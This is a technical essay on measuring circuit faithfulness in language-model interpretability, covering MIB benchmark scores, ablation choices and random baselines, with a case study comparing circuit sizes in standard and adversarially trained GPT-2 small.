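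They raise this when discussing their own method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), which addresses a case where gradients are misleading. If an attention head reads the same information from two positions, changing the attention score of one has little effect, because the head shifts its attention to the other. Each position then looks unimportant, even though changing both would have a large effect. GIM computes the gradients as if attention were spread more evenly, and also corrects for similar compensation in other parts of the network.

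GIM averages a CPR of 2.13 over the eleven combinations, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG, but both methods score 0.07 on CMD. On MCQA in Qwen, GIM more than doubles the CPR, from 1.16 to 2.47, while CMD gets slightly worse, from 0.08 to 0.10. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is better at telling helpful edges from harmful ones, an advantage that disappears when the ranking ignores signs. They call CMD flawed and report it only in an appendix.

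The objection holds for incomplete circuits, because a head that writes against the answer may be added before the heads it counteracts. Including such harmful components is not itself a mistake, since a circuit that reproduces the whole model must contain them.

How much this raises CMD depends on the range of circuit sizes it covers. If faithfulness were −1 instead of 0 at all four sizes up to 1% of the edges, CMD would rise by 0.014. That is negligible next to random circuits' CMD of 0.75, but it is half of EAP-IG's score on IOI in GPT-2 small, and enough to reorder the leading methods. Faithfulness that is still too low at 20% or 50% of the edges would raise CMD far more.

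### The 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, used MIB for an open competition in 2025. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits, and Arad and colleagues summarise the results.

Mondorf and colleagues combined existing methods. Their parallel ensemble averages the edge scores from EAP and two versions of EAP-IG. Their sequential ensemble uses EAP-IG scores to initialize mask training, which is slower. A hybrid averages all four sets of scores, and it did best. On IOI, it reached a CPR of 2.43 in GPT-2 small and 1.88 in Qwen, compared with 1.85 and 1.63 for EAP-IG. On MCQA in Qwen, it halved the CMD from 0.08 to 0.04. The hybrid has results only for these three combinations of task and model, so we don't know whether it would do as well in the larger models.

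Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. On IOI, their method did very well in GPT-2 small, with a CMD of 0.02, but failed in Qwen, with a CMD of 0.57.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept EAP-IG for scoring and worked on how to choose edges once they have scores. They noticed that the sign of a score can depend on the sample of sentences. Over ten samples, 9.1% of the edges in GPT-2 small changed sign at least once on IOI. Their remedy is bootstrapping: they draw $\tau$ new datasets from the original with replacement, score each edge on all of them, and compute the interval

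$$\mu_e \pm z\,\frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{\tau}}$$

from the mean $\mu_e$ and standard deviation $\sigma_e$ of the edge's scores, where $z$ sets the level of confidence. An edge stays available only if the whole interval lies on one side of a threshold.

To address the surplus of harmful edges under absolute ranking, they also introduced a ratio-based rule that fills a set proportion of the circuit with the edges with the highest positive scores and picks the rest by absolute value. Finally, they replaced greedy selection, which builds the circuit backwards from the output one edge at a time, with integer linear programming. This searches for the set of edges with the highest total score that stays within the edge budget and leaves every component connected.

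The table shows how three of these choices did against greedy selection on IOI, on the data that the researchers used for tuning.

| Selection | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 | CMD, Gemma-2 | CPR, GPT-2 small | CPR, Qwen-2.5 | CPR, Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.041 | 0.025 | 0.056 | 2.93 | 2.26 | 5.44 |
| Integer programming | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.065 | 2.92 | 2.19 | 5.35 |
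| Bootstrapping | 0.097 | 0.285 | 0.035 | 3.19 | 2.62 | 5.61 |
| Ratio-based | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.061 | – | – | – |

Bootstrapping raised CPR in all three models but made CMD eleven times worse in Qwen. A likely reason is that the filter discards edges that large circuits would otherwise contain, and large circuits dominate the area. The ratio-based rule nearly halved CMD in GPT-2 small. This result somewhat overstates the rule's benefit, because the researchers chose the ratio for each model and task on the same data.

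On separate test data, combining integer programming with the ratio-based rule improved CMD only from 0.0308 to 0.0294 in GPT-2 small and made it worse in Gemma. In early experiments, integer programming had found selections with much higher total scores. Nikankin and colleagues conclude from the small gain in faithfulness that the edge scores don't closely match the edges' true importance.

Their competition entry combined all three techniques. On IOI, its CPRs were 1.89 in GPT-2 small, 1.71 in Qwen, 3.01 in Gemma and 2.39 in Llama. Arad and colleagues list these next to EAP-IG scores of 1.85, 1.63, 3.20 and 2.08 and describe all of them as results on the private test set. But the EAP-IG scores are identical to those that Mueller and colleagues report for the public test set. For the private set, Mueller and colleagues report 1.89, 1.73, 3.03 and 2.04. Compared with these scores, the entry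 improved on EAP-IG only in Llama, and no longer in GPT-2 small or Qwen. The hybrid ensemble still leads on IOI when compared with the private-set scores.

### Reading the scores across models

Mueller and colleagues designed CPR and CMD to compare discovery methods, not individual circuits. They also say their treatment of minimality, the requirement that a circuit contain nothing superfluous, is useful mainly for relative comparisons. Within one row of the results table, all methods are tested on the same model, task and contrasting inputs, with the same total number of edges, so a lower CMD reflects a better series of circuits in the benchmark's sense. A lower CMD doesn't support that conclusion between rows, where these conditions are not held fixed.

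IOI is the natural task for comparing the models because all four can do it. With EAP, the CMD is 0.03 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in Qwen. With EAP-IG, the scores are 0.03 and 0.02. The models are the same in both cases, so Qwen's high score with EAP is due more to EAP than to Qwen spreading the task over many more of its edges.

The selection rule can have the same effect. In the tuning data from Nikankin and colleagues, greedy selection gives Qwen the lowest CMD, followed by GPT-2 small and then Gemma, and bootstrapping reverses that order. Nobody would recommend bootstrapping alone for CMD, but a researcher who used it on all three models would have applied a uniform procedure and ranked them the opposite way.

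Even if the rankings were equally good, the scores would measure size as a share of each model's edges. Llama-3.1 8B has the lowest EAP-IG score for IOI, at 0.01, compared with 0.03 in GPT-2 small. If both curves rise steadily to 1, these are average sizes of 1% and 3%. A model of Llama's shape has about 1.6 million edges, so 1% is about 16,000 (between 8,000 and 24,000, given the rounding), while 3% of GPT-2 small is about 1,000. Llama's circuits therefore have many times more edges, even though they are a smaller share of the model. Its smallest circuit in the benchmark may have almost 1,600 edges, so a mechanism of a few hundred edges would fall below the range that MIB measures.

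Another problem with CPR is that its ceiling differs between models, because how far a circuit can exceed the full model depends on how much the omitted components reduced the full model's performance. Gemma's 3.20 on IOI and Llama's 0.99 on arithmetic therefore don't show that the method worked three times as well in Gemma.

Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the scales differ. Before averaging, their leaderboard passes each score through a sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. This turns 3.20 into 0.96 and 0.99 into 0.73, which keeps one column from dominating the average. The sigmoid can't put the columns on a common scale, because it is the same for every column, whatever that column's limits.

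Recent papers have used the scores as intended, to evaluate methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses CMD to test RelP, a replacement for integrated gradients, on five tasks in Llama 3.1. RelP came first on three tasks and second on the other two. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports both scores for a new discovery method that performs about as well as EAP and EAP-IG.

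A researcher could still use the nine circuits behind each score to compare models at equal faithfulness, by finding where each curve crosses the target instead of taking the area. The grid of sizes limits the precision, because neighbouring sizes differ by a factor of 2 or 2.5. In the invented example, A crosses 85% faithfulness between 0.5% and 1% of the edges and B between 5% and 10%, so B's share could be from 5 to 20 times A's. Testing a few extra circuits within those two intervals would narrow the range.

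## One circuit scored under different ablations

Finding where two models' faithfulness curves cross 85% is useful only if 85% means the same thing on both curves. Even within one model, a circuit's faithfulness depends on how the experimenter ablates everything outside it.

### Three published circuits, rescored

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, scored three circuits published by other researchers, each in several ways. The first was Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. The Docstring circuit, in a four-layer model with no MLPs, fills in the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. The Sports Players circuit, in Pythia 2.8B, retrieves the sport an athlete plays. Miller and colleagues also compared the procedures of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same.

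Wang and colleagues reported 87% for IOI using mean ablation of whole heads. They computed each mean from about seven sentences per template, accounted for the token positions at which each head has a role, and divided the circuit's average logit difference by the full model's. Miller and colleagues changed these choices one at a time.

| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
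| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
| Take the stand-in from one other sentence instead of a mean | Lower, though not significantly so for edges |
| Ablate at every token position instead of the specified ones | Lower |
| Compute the mean from more sentences | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each sentence, then average | Substantially higher |

The first row shows the most literal test of Wang and colleagues' claim, because they described their circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions and this test ablates edges at those positions. The median score was well over 100%. Miller and colleagues think such a score would have made the original researchers less confident and might have led them to choose different edges.

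The last row concerns whether to average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the full model's gives 1.75 / 2.05, or 85%. Averaging the two sentences' percentages, 75% and 500%, gives 288%. A sentence on which the full model barely prefers either name can dominate the average of percentages, and Miller and colleagues found individual sentences with scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

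*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) averages the ratios, while *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* divides one average by the other. Both cite the same work by Marks and colleagues for their procedure.

The other two circuits were just as sensitive, and not always in the same direction. For IOI, ignoring token positions lowered the score, but for Docstring, respecting them did. On Sports Players, mean ablation of the whole model left it guessing among three sports and right about a third of the time. When the stand-in came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, the ablated model and the circuit both scored 0%, because the stand-in itself pointed to a wrong answer. (The researchers who found that circuit wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, so this doesn't refute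 them.)

### What the stand-in leaves in place

Mean and counterfactual ablation remove only what varies between prompts. If a component outputs the same vector for every prompt in the task, its replacement is identical to the original, so the circuit doesn't need that component's edges. Zero ablation also removes the constant part.

A LessWrong post by Niels and Iván, two participants in a research training programme, gives a toy example in which component A does the task perfectly and two other components always output +1 and −1, which cancel. Under zero ablation, the circuit with A alone scores 1, A with one of the two constants scores 0, and all three together score 1. Under counterfactual ablation, all three circuits would score 1, because the components left out would still contribute their constants.

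Miller and colleagues found the same effect in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which computes what share of the characters so far are "x". One edge in this model gives an attention head only the position of each token. Positions don't change between prompts, so the edge belongs to the correct circuit under zero ablation but not under counterfactual ablation. Conmy and colleagues had tested three discovery algorithms on this model using counterfactual ablation, but they counted the edge as part of the correct circuit, and the algorithms appeared to fail. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges and compared all three with the correct circuit for counterfactual ablation. All three recovered it perfectly.

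Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Researchers can use zero ablation if they want the IOI circuit to include the components that make the model predict a name, or mean ablation if they want only the components that determine which name it predicts.

The choice of ablation could easily distort a comparison between models. Suppose two models choose between the names with the same number of edges, but one of them relies on constant signals from many more components. Under zero ablation, its circuit must include the edges that carry those constants, so it will be larger than the other model's at any given faithfulness target. Under counterfactual ablation, the two circuits could be the same size. Both results would be correct, but the first includes the edges that carry constants, while the second counts only the edges used to choose between the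 names.

### How later studies chose

There is still no standard ablation. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses mean ablation. In early experiments for that paper, activation patching, which replaces activations with those from another input, made good scores much easier to get but led to unsatisfying circuits. Miller and colleagues had found the opposite effect on scores for IOI, where replacements from another sentence lowered the score, so neither ablation is consistently stricter.

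*CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for circuit discovery, scores circuits of whole components for IOI in GPT-2 small by both causal patching and zero ablation. The circuit found by a discovery method called CD-T scored 0.89 and 1.00 respectively, while two other methods, IBCircuit and ACDC, produced circuits that scored 0.49 and 0.71 (IBCircuit) and 0.21 and 0.04 (ACDC). The ranking is the same under both tests, but the IBCircuit result would meet a 70% target only under zero ablation. The CD-T circuit did well on both tests without containing any of the heads in the published IOI circuit, which is a reason for caution about faithfulness scores in general.

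Changing the ablation can also reorder circuits of equal size. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) swapped some components of published circuits for random ones from outside the circuit, so that all the variants for a task had the same size. They scored the variants' faithfulness under three ablations. They also tested each variant on new prompts and counted the pairs in which the more faithful variant did worse. For most tasks, the test measured how often the variant gave the same answer as the intact model. For the task of completing a year so that it is later than another, it measured how often the completed year was later.

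On the task with years, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse in 4.4% of pairs when ablation used values from other prompts and in 53.4% when it used zeros, so zero ablation ranked the circuits about as well as chance. In the pairs that zero ablation misranked, the circuit with the higher score gave a later year 26 percentage points less often than the other circuit, on average. On IOI, mean ablation was the worst of the three methods, misranking 24.7% of pairs, compared with 19.5% for zeros and 6.1% for values from other prompts.

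These rates are somewhat biased against zero and mean ablation, because Geng and colleagues also used stand-ins from other prompts when they tested the circuits on new prompts. A high rate for zero ablation therefore shows that it ranks circuits differently from stand-ins, not necessarily that its ranking is wrong. But even when the original scoring and the test on new prompts used the same ablation, 13% to 24% of pairs were misranked among circuits from four real discovery methods.

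Changing the ablation method may shift individual scores without overturning a broad conclusion. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used zero ablation to test whether removing one task's circuit harms that task more than others. They repeated the experiments with mean ablation, and their conclusions held. Much smaller shifts in scores could invalidate a claim that one model's circuit is 1.5 times the size of another's.

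### Each model has its own denominator

Two researchers could agree on every detail of the ablation and still find that 85% means different things in their models. The full score and the ablated score in the formula are each model's own. A circuit that reaches a target $t$ must have a task score of

$$m(\text{circuit}) = m(\text{all ablated}) + t\,\big[m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{all ablated})\big].$$

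In the following invented example, the contrasting sentence reverses the right answer, and one model is much more confident than the other. The KL divergence in the table measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is calculated here over only the two names.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, full model | 4 | 1 |
| Logit difference, all ablated | −4 | −1 |
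| Logit difference of a circuit at 85% | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| Loss compared with the full model | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Odds of right name to wrong name, full model | 55 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| Odds of right name to wrong name, circuit | 16 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| KL divergence of circuit from model | 0.019 | 0.009 |

Both circuits have a faithfulness of 0.85, but the first has lost four times as much logit difference and is twice as far from its model in KL divergence. The first circuit's predictions also remain far more confident than the second's, so which circuit better reproduces its model depends on the measure.

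A target in absolute loss avoids the denominator. For example, sparse and dense transformers have been pruned to the same task loss. But the same allowed increase in loss is a looser standard for a weaker model. Letting each circuit's loss rise by 0.3 would require a faithfulness of 96% from Model 1 and 85% from Model 2. Letting it rise by 2 would require 75% from Model 1 and 0% from Model 2, so even a fully ablated Model 2 would pass.

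KL divergence has no denominator either. For a prompt $x$, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_M \,\|\, p_C) = \sum_{w} p_M(w \mid x)\,\log\frac{p_M(w \mid x)}{p_C(w \mid x)},$$

where $p_M$ and $p_C$ are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to each possible next token $w$. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses it as the measure of faithfulness. It is 0 only when the two distributions match exactly, so a circuit can't improve its score by outdoing the model. On the other hand, it charges the circuit for every token in the vocabulary, including those that have nothing to do with the task. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes the more usual approach, which defines the behaviour as the change in a task score between the contrasting input and the clean one, but notes that earlier researchers have also recommended KL divergence.

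Agreement on the top answer is the easiest measure to explain, and it means roughly the same thing in any model. On every task except the one with years, Geng and colleagues count how often the circuit gives the model's answer, even when that answer is wrong. But the measure is coarse. By their count, the published IOI circuit gives the same answer as GPT-2 small 99% of the time, although its logit difference fell 13% short of the model's in the original test. In the invented example, both circuits still prefer the right name. Geng and colleagues point out that a small change can flip an answer when the model is nearly undecided, while a larger change elsewhere may leave the answer unchanged.

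I don't expect any of these measures to make two models comparable if one is much better at the task, so it makes sense to match their competence first.

### Scores above 1

Hanna and Mueller studied how Pythia-70M and Gemma-2 2B process sentences that are ambiguous partway through. For example, "The guitarist knew the song" could end there or continue with "was too long", and "After the politician signed the bill" could be followed by a comma or by "was". Their circuits consist of features from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's activations into more interpretable parts. They kept the features whose effect met a minimum and then measured the circuits' faithfulness.

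| Sentence type | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| "knew the song" | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| "signed the bill" | 3.48 | 0.23 |

The faithfulness score of 3.48 comes from a circuit of only 65 features. Hanna and Mueller think the circuit lacks many features that favour the comma, leaving nothing to counteract those that favour "was". Their formula calculates a ratio for each sentence and then averages the ratios, so a few sentences with small denominators might also have raised the score. When they lowered the minimum effect a feature needed to be included, the circuit grew and faithfulness approached 1 slowly, though not at every step. It took many hundreds of features to get close in Pythia and more than a thousand in Gemma.

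A search for the smallest circuit that reaches 85% faithfulness would accept the 65-feature circuit, or an even smaller one. But on the faithfulness scale, that circuit is 2.48 away from the full model, more than twice as far as a fully ablated model, which is 1 away.

It's also harder to find the right size when a curve overshoots. Take these invented values:

| Features kept | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 640 |
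|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The smallest circuit above 85% has 40 features. A binary search is reliable only if every circuit larger than a successful one also succeeds. If it tests 160 features first, it moves down and ends at 40. If it tests 320 first, that circuit fails, so the search moves up and ends at 640. A researcher could therefore get a sixteenfold difference in size between two models with identical curves by starting the searches at different sizes.

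Requiring faithfulness between 0.85 and 1.15 excludes the circuits of 80 and 160 features but still accepts the one with 40, even though faithfulness then rises above 1.15 as more features are added. A safer rule is to take the smallest size from which faithfulness stays within the band. Here that size is 640 features, and finding it requires testing larger circuits even after one has passed.

Wu and Barez's measure deals with overshoot by limiting the score. In terms of ordinary faithfulness $f$, it is

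$$\text{NDF} = 1 - \min(|1 - f|,\ 1),$$

so 1.2 counts the same as 0.8, and anything above 2 or below 0 counts as 0. They introduced it because faithfulness was erratic on single exam questions. On one question, Llama 3.2 1B scored −0.04 on the real prompt and −0.16 on the contrasting one, a gap so small that a circuit with a score of 0.10 had a faithfulness of 2.15. On another, the model did better on the contrasting prompt, with 0.39 against 0.17. A circuit that scored 0.09 then had a faithfulness of 1.32, which looks like an improvement on the model, although the circuit did worse. The new measure gives 0 and 0.68. It still divides by each model's own range, so it doesn't solve the problem of the two models with different confidence.

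### Layers that come free

When Hanna and Mueller measured faithfulness, they automatically included all the early features. In Pythia these came from the embeddings and the first layer, and in Gemma from the first three layers. Many features in the first layers detect a particular word, and if that word occurs in only one sentence of the dataset, the feature's average effect is too small for it to be selected. Without such features, the later layers would lack information about what the sentence contains.

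The reasoning is sound, and they looked for the word detectors in each model instead of using the same number of free layers for both. But the size of a circuit now depends on where the free layers end. If a mechanism uses 100 features and 60 of them are in free layers, the count of selected features is 40. In a model where more of the same mechanism is in later layers, the count might be 80. Gemma also had more free layers than Pythia when it got its low scores, although they were a smaller share of the model (three of 26 layers, compared with one of six in Pythia-70M).

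### What random circuits score

On Wu and Barez's measure, a random selection of edges can achieve a faithfulness of 0.2. Random circuits scored around 0.1 to 0.2, not 0, on the exam questions in MMLU and ARC. Wu and Barez explain that the real prompt and the contrasting one both list the answer options, so the model spreads its preferences over the option letters in either case. On a few questions, a random circuit lands closer to the full model than the ablated model does. The measure can't go below 0, so large misses on other questions don't offset these chance matches.

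The scores of random circuits also change with size. Wu and Barez drew ten random circuits for each question and kept the best. Its score stayed near 0.2 up to about 50,000 edges, or 13% of Llama 3.2 1B's graph, and then rose. Up to about 200,000 edges, the best random circuits scored better than those that EAP-IG found from the question alone. A score well above random at 5,000 edges may therefore be no better than random at 100,000. If two models need circuits of very different sizes to reach the same faithfulness, each circuit should be compared with random ones of its own size.

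Checks of this kind are now fairly common. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random edge sets of the same size, and every circuit outperforms all 100. *MechRL* (2026), which trains an agent to search for circuits, compares circuits at matched faithfulness and also checks that a random subgraph of the same size is unfaithful. Li and Subramani match their random controls by component type as well as number. MLPs make up only about 4% of the components in Llama 3.2 3B but up to 41% of a circuit, so controls drawn without regard to type would consist almost entirely of attention heads.

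In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues turned the comparison into a formal test. They built each random circuit from random paths between the input and the output, so that it could carry information through the model. Their null hypothesis is that the circuit under test is more faithful than at most 90% of random circuits. To reject it at the 5% significance level with 100 random circuits, the circuit has to be more faithful than at least 96 of them.

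The published IOI circuit passed this test even against random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. If a task depends on 100 particular edges and a random circuit keeps each edge with probability 0.9, the chance that it keeps all of them is $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000. Beating random circuits is therefore easy, and it is only weak evidence that a circuit is complete.

Shi and colleagues also ran a much stricter test of whether a circuit is equivalent to the model. Each should outperform the other on about half of the prompts, within a tolerance of ten percentage points. All four circuits from trained models failed. The IOI circuit outperformed GPT-2 small on only 24% of prompts, and the other three outperformed their models on between 3% and 10%. The published circuits for IOI and for comparing years also weren't minimal, since Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges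 from the first and about half from the second with little effect on faithfulness. For this reason alone, it would be a mistake to use the published sizes of these circuits in a comparison between models.

The choice of ablation also mattered here. With counterfactual ablation, knocking out the entire model did less damage on these two tasks than knocking out only the circuit. This odd result disappeared with zero ablation.

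### Settings to fix before choosing a target

Both models need the same clean and contrasting prompts, and the same kind of replacement for ablated activations. For mean ablation, the average should cover the same sentences in both. Different tokenisers can make the prompts hard to match, since a name that is one token in GPT-2 may be two in another model. The simplest fix is to use only names that are single tokens in both.

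The researcher should ablate the same kind of unit in each model, whether edges, whole components or features, and distinguish token positions in both models or in neither. If some layers are included in the circuit without counting toward its size, the researcher should choose them by the same rule in both models, and it would help to report the circuit's size with and without them.

A comparison must also use the same task score, order of averaging and method of building random baseline circuits for every model, and the same rule for accepting a circuit, including how it treats scores above 1. Each model's full and ablated scores should appear next to the percentages so that a reader can work out whether 85% stands for a logit difference of 2.8 or 0.7.

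## Standard and adversarially trained GPT-2

Elimadi compared two versions of GPT-2 small that differ only in their last stage of training. Because they have the same architecture, 1,000 edges is the same share of each graph, and differences in width and depth don't complicate the comparison. But which version has the smaller circuit still depends on the faithfulness target.

The experiment tests whether adversarial training, which means training a model on inputs altered to make it fail, leads to smaller circuits. Neural networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap, which is called superposition. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that this overlap may be a major reason why tiny changes to an input can fool a network. They found that adversarial training controls the amount of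 superposition in toy models. A model with less overlap might have mechanisms that are easier to isolate, and therefore smaller circuits. Elimadi notes that adversarial training could also make circuits larger by adding redundant or compensating pathways.

### Matching competence before comparing circuits

Elimadi first tried to train the models from scratch on 9.9 billion tokens. The standard one got only 55.4% of IOI prompts right, so there was no working mechanism to compare. The published GPT-2 small gets 99.7%, and Elimadi therefore started every model from that checkpoint and trained it on a further billion tokens of web text, in the same order. The standard version minimised the ordinary prediction loss. The adversarial versions minimised

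$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss under attack. The attack shifts each token's embedding in ten steps, each in the direction that most increases the loss, and keeps the total shift within a set radius. Three radii (5%, 7.5% and 10% of the average embedding length) and two values of $\alpha$ (0.2 and 0.5) gave six adversarial models.

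To qualify for the comparison, an adversarially trained model had to get at least 85% of IOI prompts right. Its loss under the ten-step attack also had to be within 0.10 of its loss under a one-step attack. This excludes models that resist only weak attacks. For example, an early model trained against a one-step attack had a loss of 1.20 under that attack and 24.70 under the ten-step one. Four of the six models qualified, and Elimadi chose the most robust, which had the largest radius and the larger $\alpha$. The ten-step attack raises its loss by 0.36, compared with 1.64 for the standard model.

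On 1,000 IOI prompts, the standard model gets 99.6% right and the adversarially trained one 99.4%, a difference of two prompts. A smaller circuit in one of them therefore can't be explained by that model losing the ability to do the task. But accuracy this close to 100% is weak evidence that the models are equally good at the task. A prompt counts as correct whenever the logit difference is positive, so a model's logit difference could halve on every prompt without changing its accuracy.

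Elimadi doesn't report the two models' average logit differences, though there is some reason to want them. On the task of completing a year so that it is later than another, the standard model scored 0.671 and the robust one 0.442, where the score is the probability on later years minus the probability on the rest. This score fell smoothly as the models became more robust, while IOI accuracy stayed between 99.4% and 99.6% in all seven models.

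### Sizes at five targets

Elimadi ranked the edges with EAP-IG on 200 IOI prompts. In half, the repeated name comes second, as in "Mary and John", and in the other half it comes first. The contrasting prompts swap the names, which reverses the right answer. Elimadi then measured faithfulness at 16 circuit sizes and recorded the first size to reach each target.

| Target faithfulness | Edges, standard model | Edges, robust model |
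|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

A researcher who had chosen 70% faithfulness in advance would have concluded that adversarial training makes the circuit about twice as large. One who had chosen 85% would have concluded that it makes no difference, and one who had chosen 95% that it makes the circuit eight times smaller. All three would have compared the models at equal faithfulness, with the same prompts and the same ablation.

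The raw values in the appendix make the reason plain.

| Edges kept | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 4 | −0.97 | −0.98 |
| 8 | −0.23 | −0.49 |
| 16 | −0.78 | −0.76 |
| 32 | −1.08 | −0.89 |
| 64 | −0.46 | −0.53 |
| 128 | 0.13 | −0.09 |
| 256 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 512 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4,000 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 8,000 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 16,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
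| 32,491 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The standard model's circuits are more faithful from 64 to 512 edges, and the robust model's from 1,000 edges onwards. Linear interpolation between the measured points puts the crossing at about 850 edges and a faithfulness of about 0.84. The 80% and 85% targets lie on either side of this crossing, so the ties at both are unsurprising. By the same interpolation, the standard model reaches 70% at roughly 490 edges and the robust model at roughly 630, so the measured twofold difference in edges at that target is probably mostly due to the wide spacing of the edge counts tested.

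Comparing the models at a fixed size wouldn't have avoided the problem, because which model leads depends on the size chosen. The standard model leads by 0.12 at 512 edges, but the robust one leads by 0.08 at 2,000.

Above the crossing, the standard model's curve is almost flat up to 8,000 edges, so a small difference in faithfulness makes a large difference in the circuit size needed to reach a target. The two models are 0.04 apart at 1,000 edges, but the 90% target happens to fall between them, and the standard model doesn't reach it until 4,000. It would reach 90% at 2,000 edges if its faithfulness were 0.02 higher at every incomplete size, and at 16,000 if it were 0.02 lower.

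The standard model's circuit size at 95% faithfulness is less sensitive, since neither of these shifts would move it from 16,000 edges. The robust model's is more sensitive, because its faithfulness reaches 0.97 at 2,000 edges, drops to 0.92 at 4,000 and recovers to 0.98 at 8,000. If we use the first size that reaches 95%, the robust model's circuit is one eighth the size of the standard model's. If we use the size from which faithfulness stays above 95%, the robust model needs 8,000 edges, which is only half as many as the standard model. At 90%, both rules give the same sizes.

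### Why the area favours the standard model

Elimadi also reports the area under each curve, which is 0.87 for the standard model and 0.60 for the robust one. The standard model does better by this measure, even though it needs four times as many edges as the robust model to reach 90% faithfulness and eight times as many to reach 95%.

Elimadi calculates the area with the trapezoidal rule, as in CPR, but over the natural logarithm of the number of edges, so the strip between sizes $k_i$ and $k_{i+1}$ is $\ln(k_{i+1}/k_i)$ wide. Applying this rule to the rounded values in the table reproduces both published areas. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1 at every size would have an area of $\ln 32{,}491 \approx 10.4$, so the two models' average faithfulness along this axis is only about 0.08 and 0.06. Negative area at small sizes cancels most of the positive area at large sizes.

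Each doubling of circuit size has the same weight, so the step from one edge to two counts as much as the step from 4,000 to 8,000. Circuits of up to 64 edges take up 40% of the axis, and both models score below zero throughout that range. The standard model's total lead is 0.27. The measurement at 8 edges alone adds 0.18 to that lead, and the one at 32 edges subtracts 0.13. If the axis began at 256 edges instead of one, the robust model would be slightly ahead.

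On a linear axis running from no edges to all of them, the same measurements give areas of about 0.94 for the standard model and 0.96 for the robust one. Neither curve rises above 1, so the area between the curve and 1, which CMD measures, is about 0.06 and 0.04 respectively, which also favours the robust model. A researcher can therefore reverse the result by changing the horizontal axis, without running either model again.

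When one curve lies above the other at every size, the area under the curve ranks the same model first whichever axis is used. When the curves cross, the area combines the standard model's lead at a few hundred edges with the robust model's lead at a few thousand, and the choice of axis determines how much weight each lead gets. Elimadi rightly uses the area only to describe how much behaviour partial subgraphs recover, and makes no claim about circuit size from it.

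The area also depends on the discovery method. Elimadi piloted EAP-GP, a variant of EAP-IG that chooses a different path between the two inputs to avoid regions where the gradient is uninformative. EAP-GP ranked the edges badly, with areas of −0.97 for the standard model and −0.70 for the robust one, so the robust model scored higher under this method. Elimadi chose EAP-IG because it gave larger areas, and did so before comparing the two models. This guards against picking the method that gives the preferred answer, but the result still comes from a single method.

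### Results that repeat and results that don't

Elimadi ran the same procedure on the rest of the adversarial models and on a new pair trained on FineWeb, another collection of web text. The table lists the other three adversarial models that qualified, followed by the new pair.

| Model | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius 5%, α = 0.5 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
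| Radius 7.5%, α = 0.5 | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Radius 10%, α = 0.2 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| FineWeb, standard | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| FineWeb, robust | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The robust models' advantage at 90% and 95% faithfulness appears in every row. The two adversarially trained models that failed the test against stronger attacks also have this advantage, although one of them needed 2,000 edges to reach 80% and 85%, more than the standard model.

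The standard model's advantage at 70% doesn't replicate. One of the adversarial models ties with it there, and on FineWeb the order reverses, with the robust model level or ahead at all five targets. The main pair illustrates crossing curves well, but it doesn't show that adversarial training generally makes the first 70% of the behaviour harder to recover.

These comparisons are not fully independent, because all the adversarial models trained on the first corpus share one standard model as their control. If that model's long plateau were an accident of its training run, it would affect all of these comparisons. An accident is less likely because the FineWeb pair has a second control, which also needs 4,000 edges for 90%.

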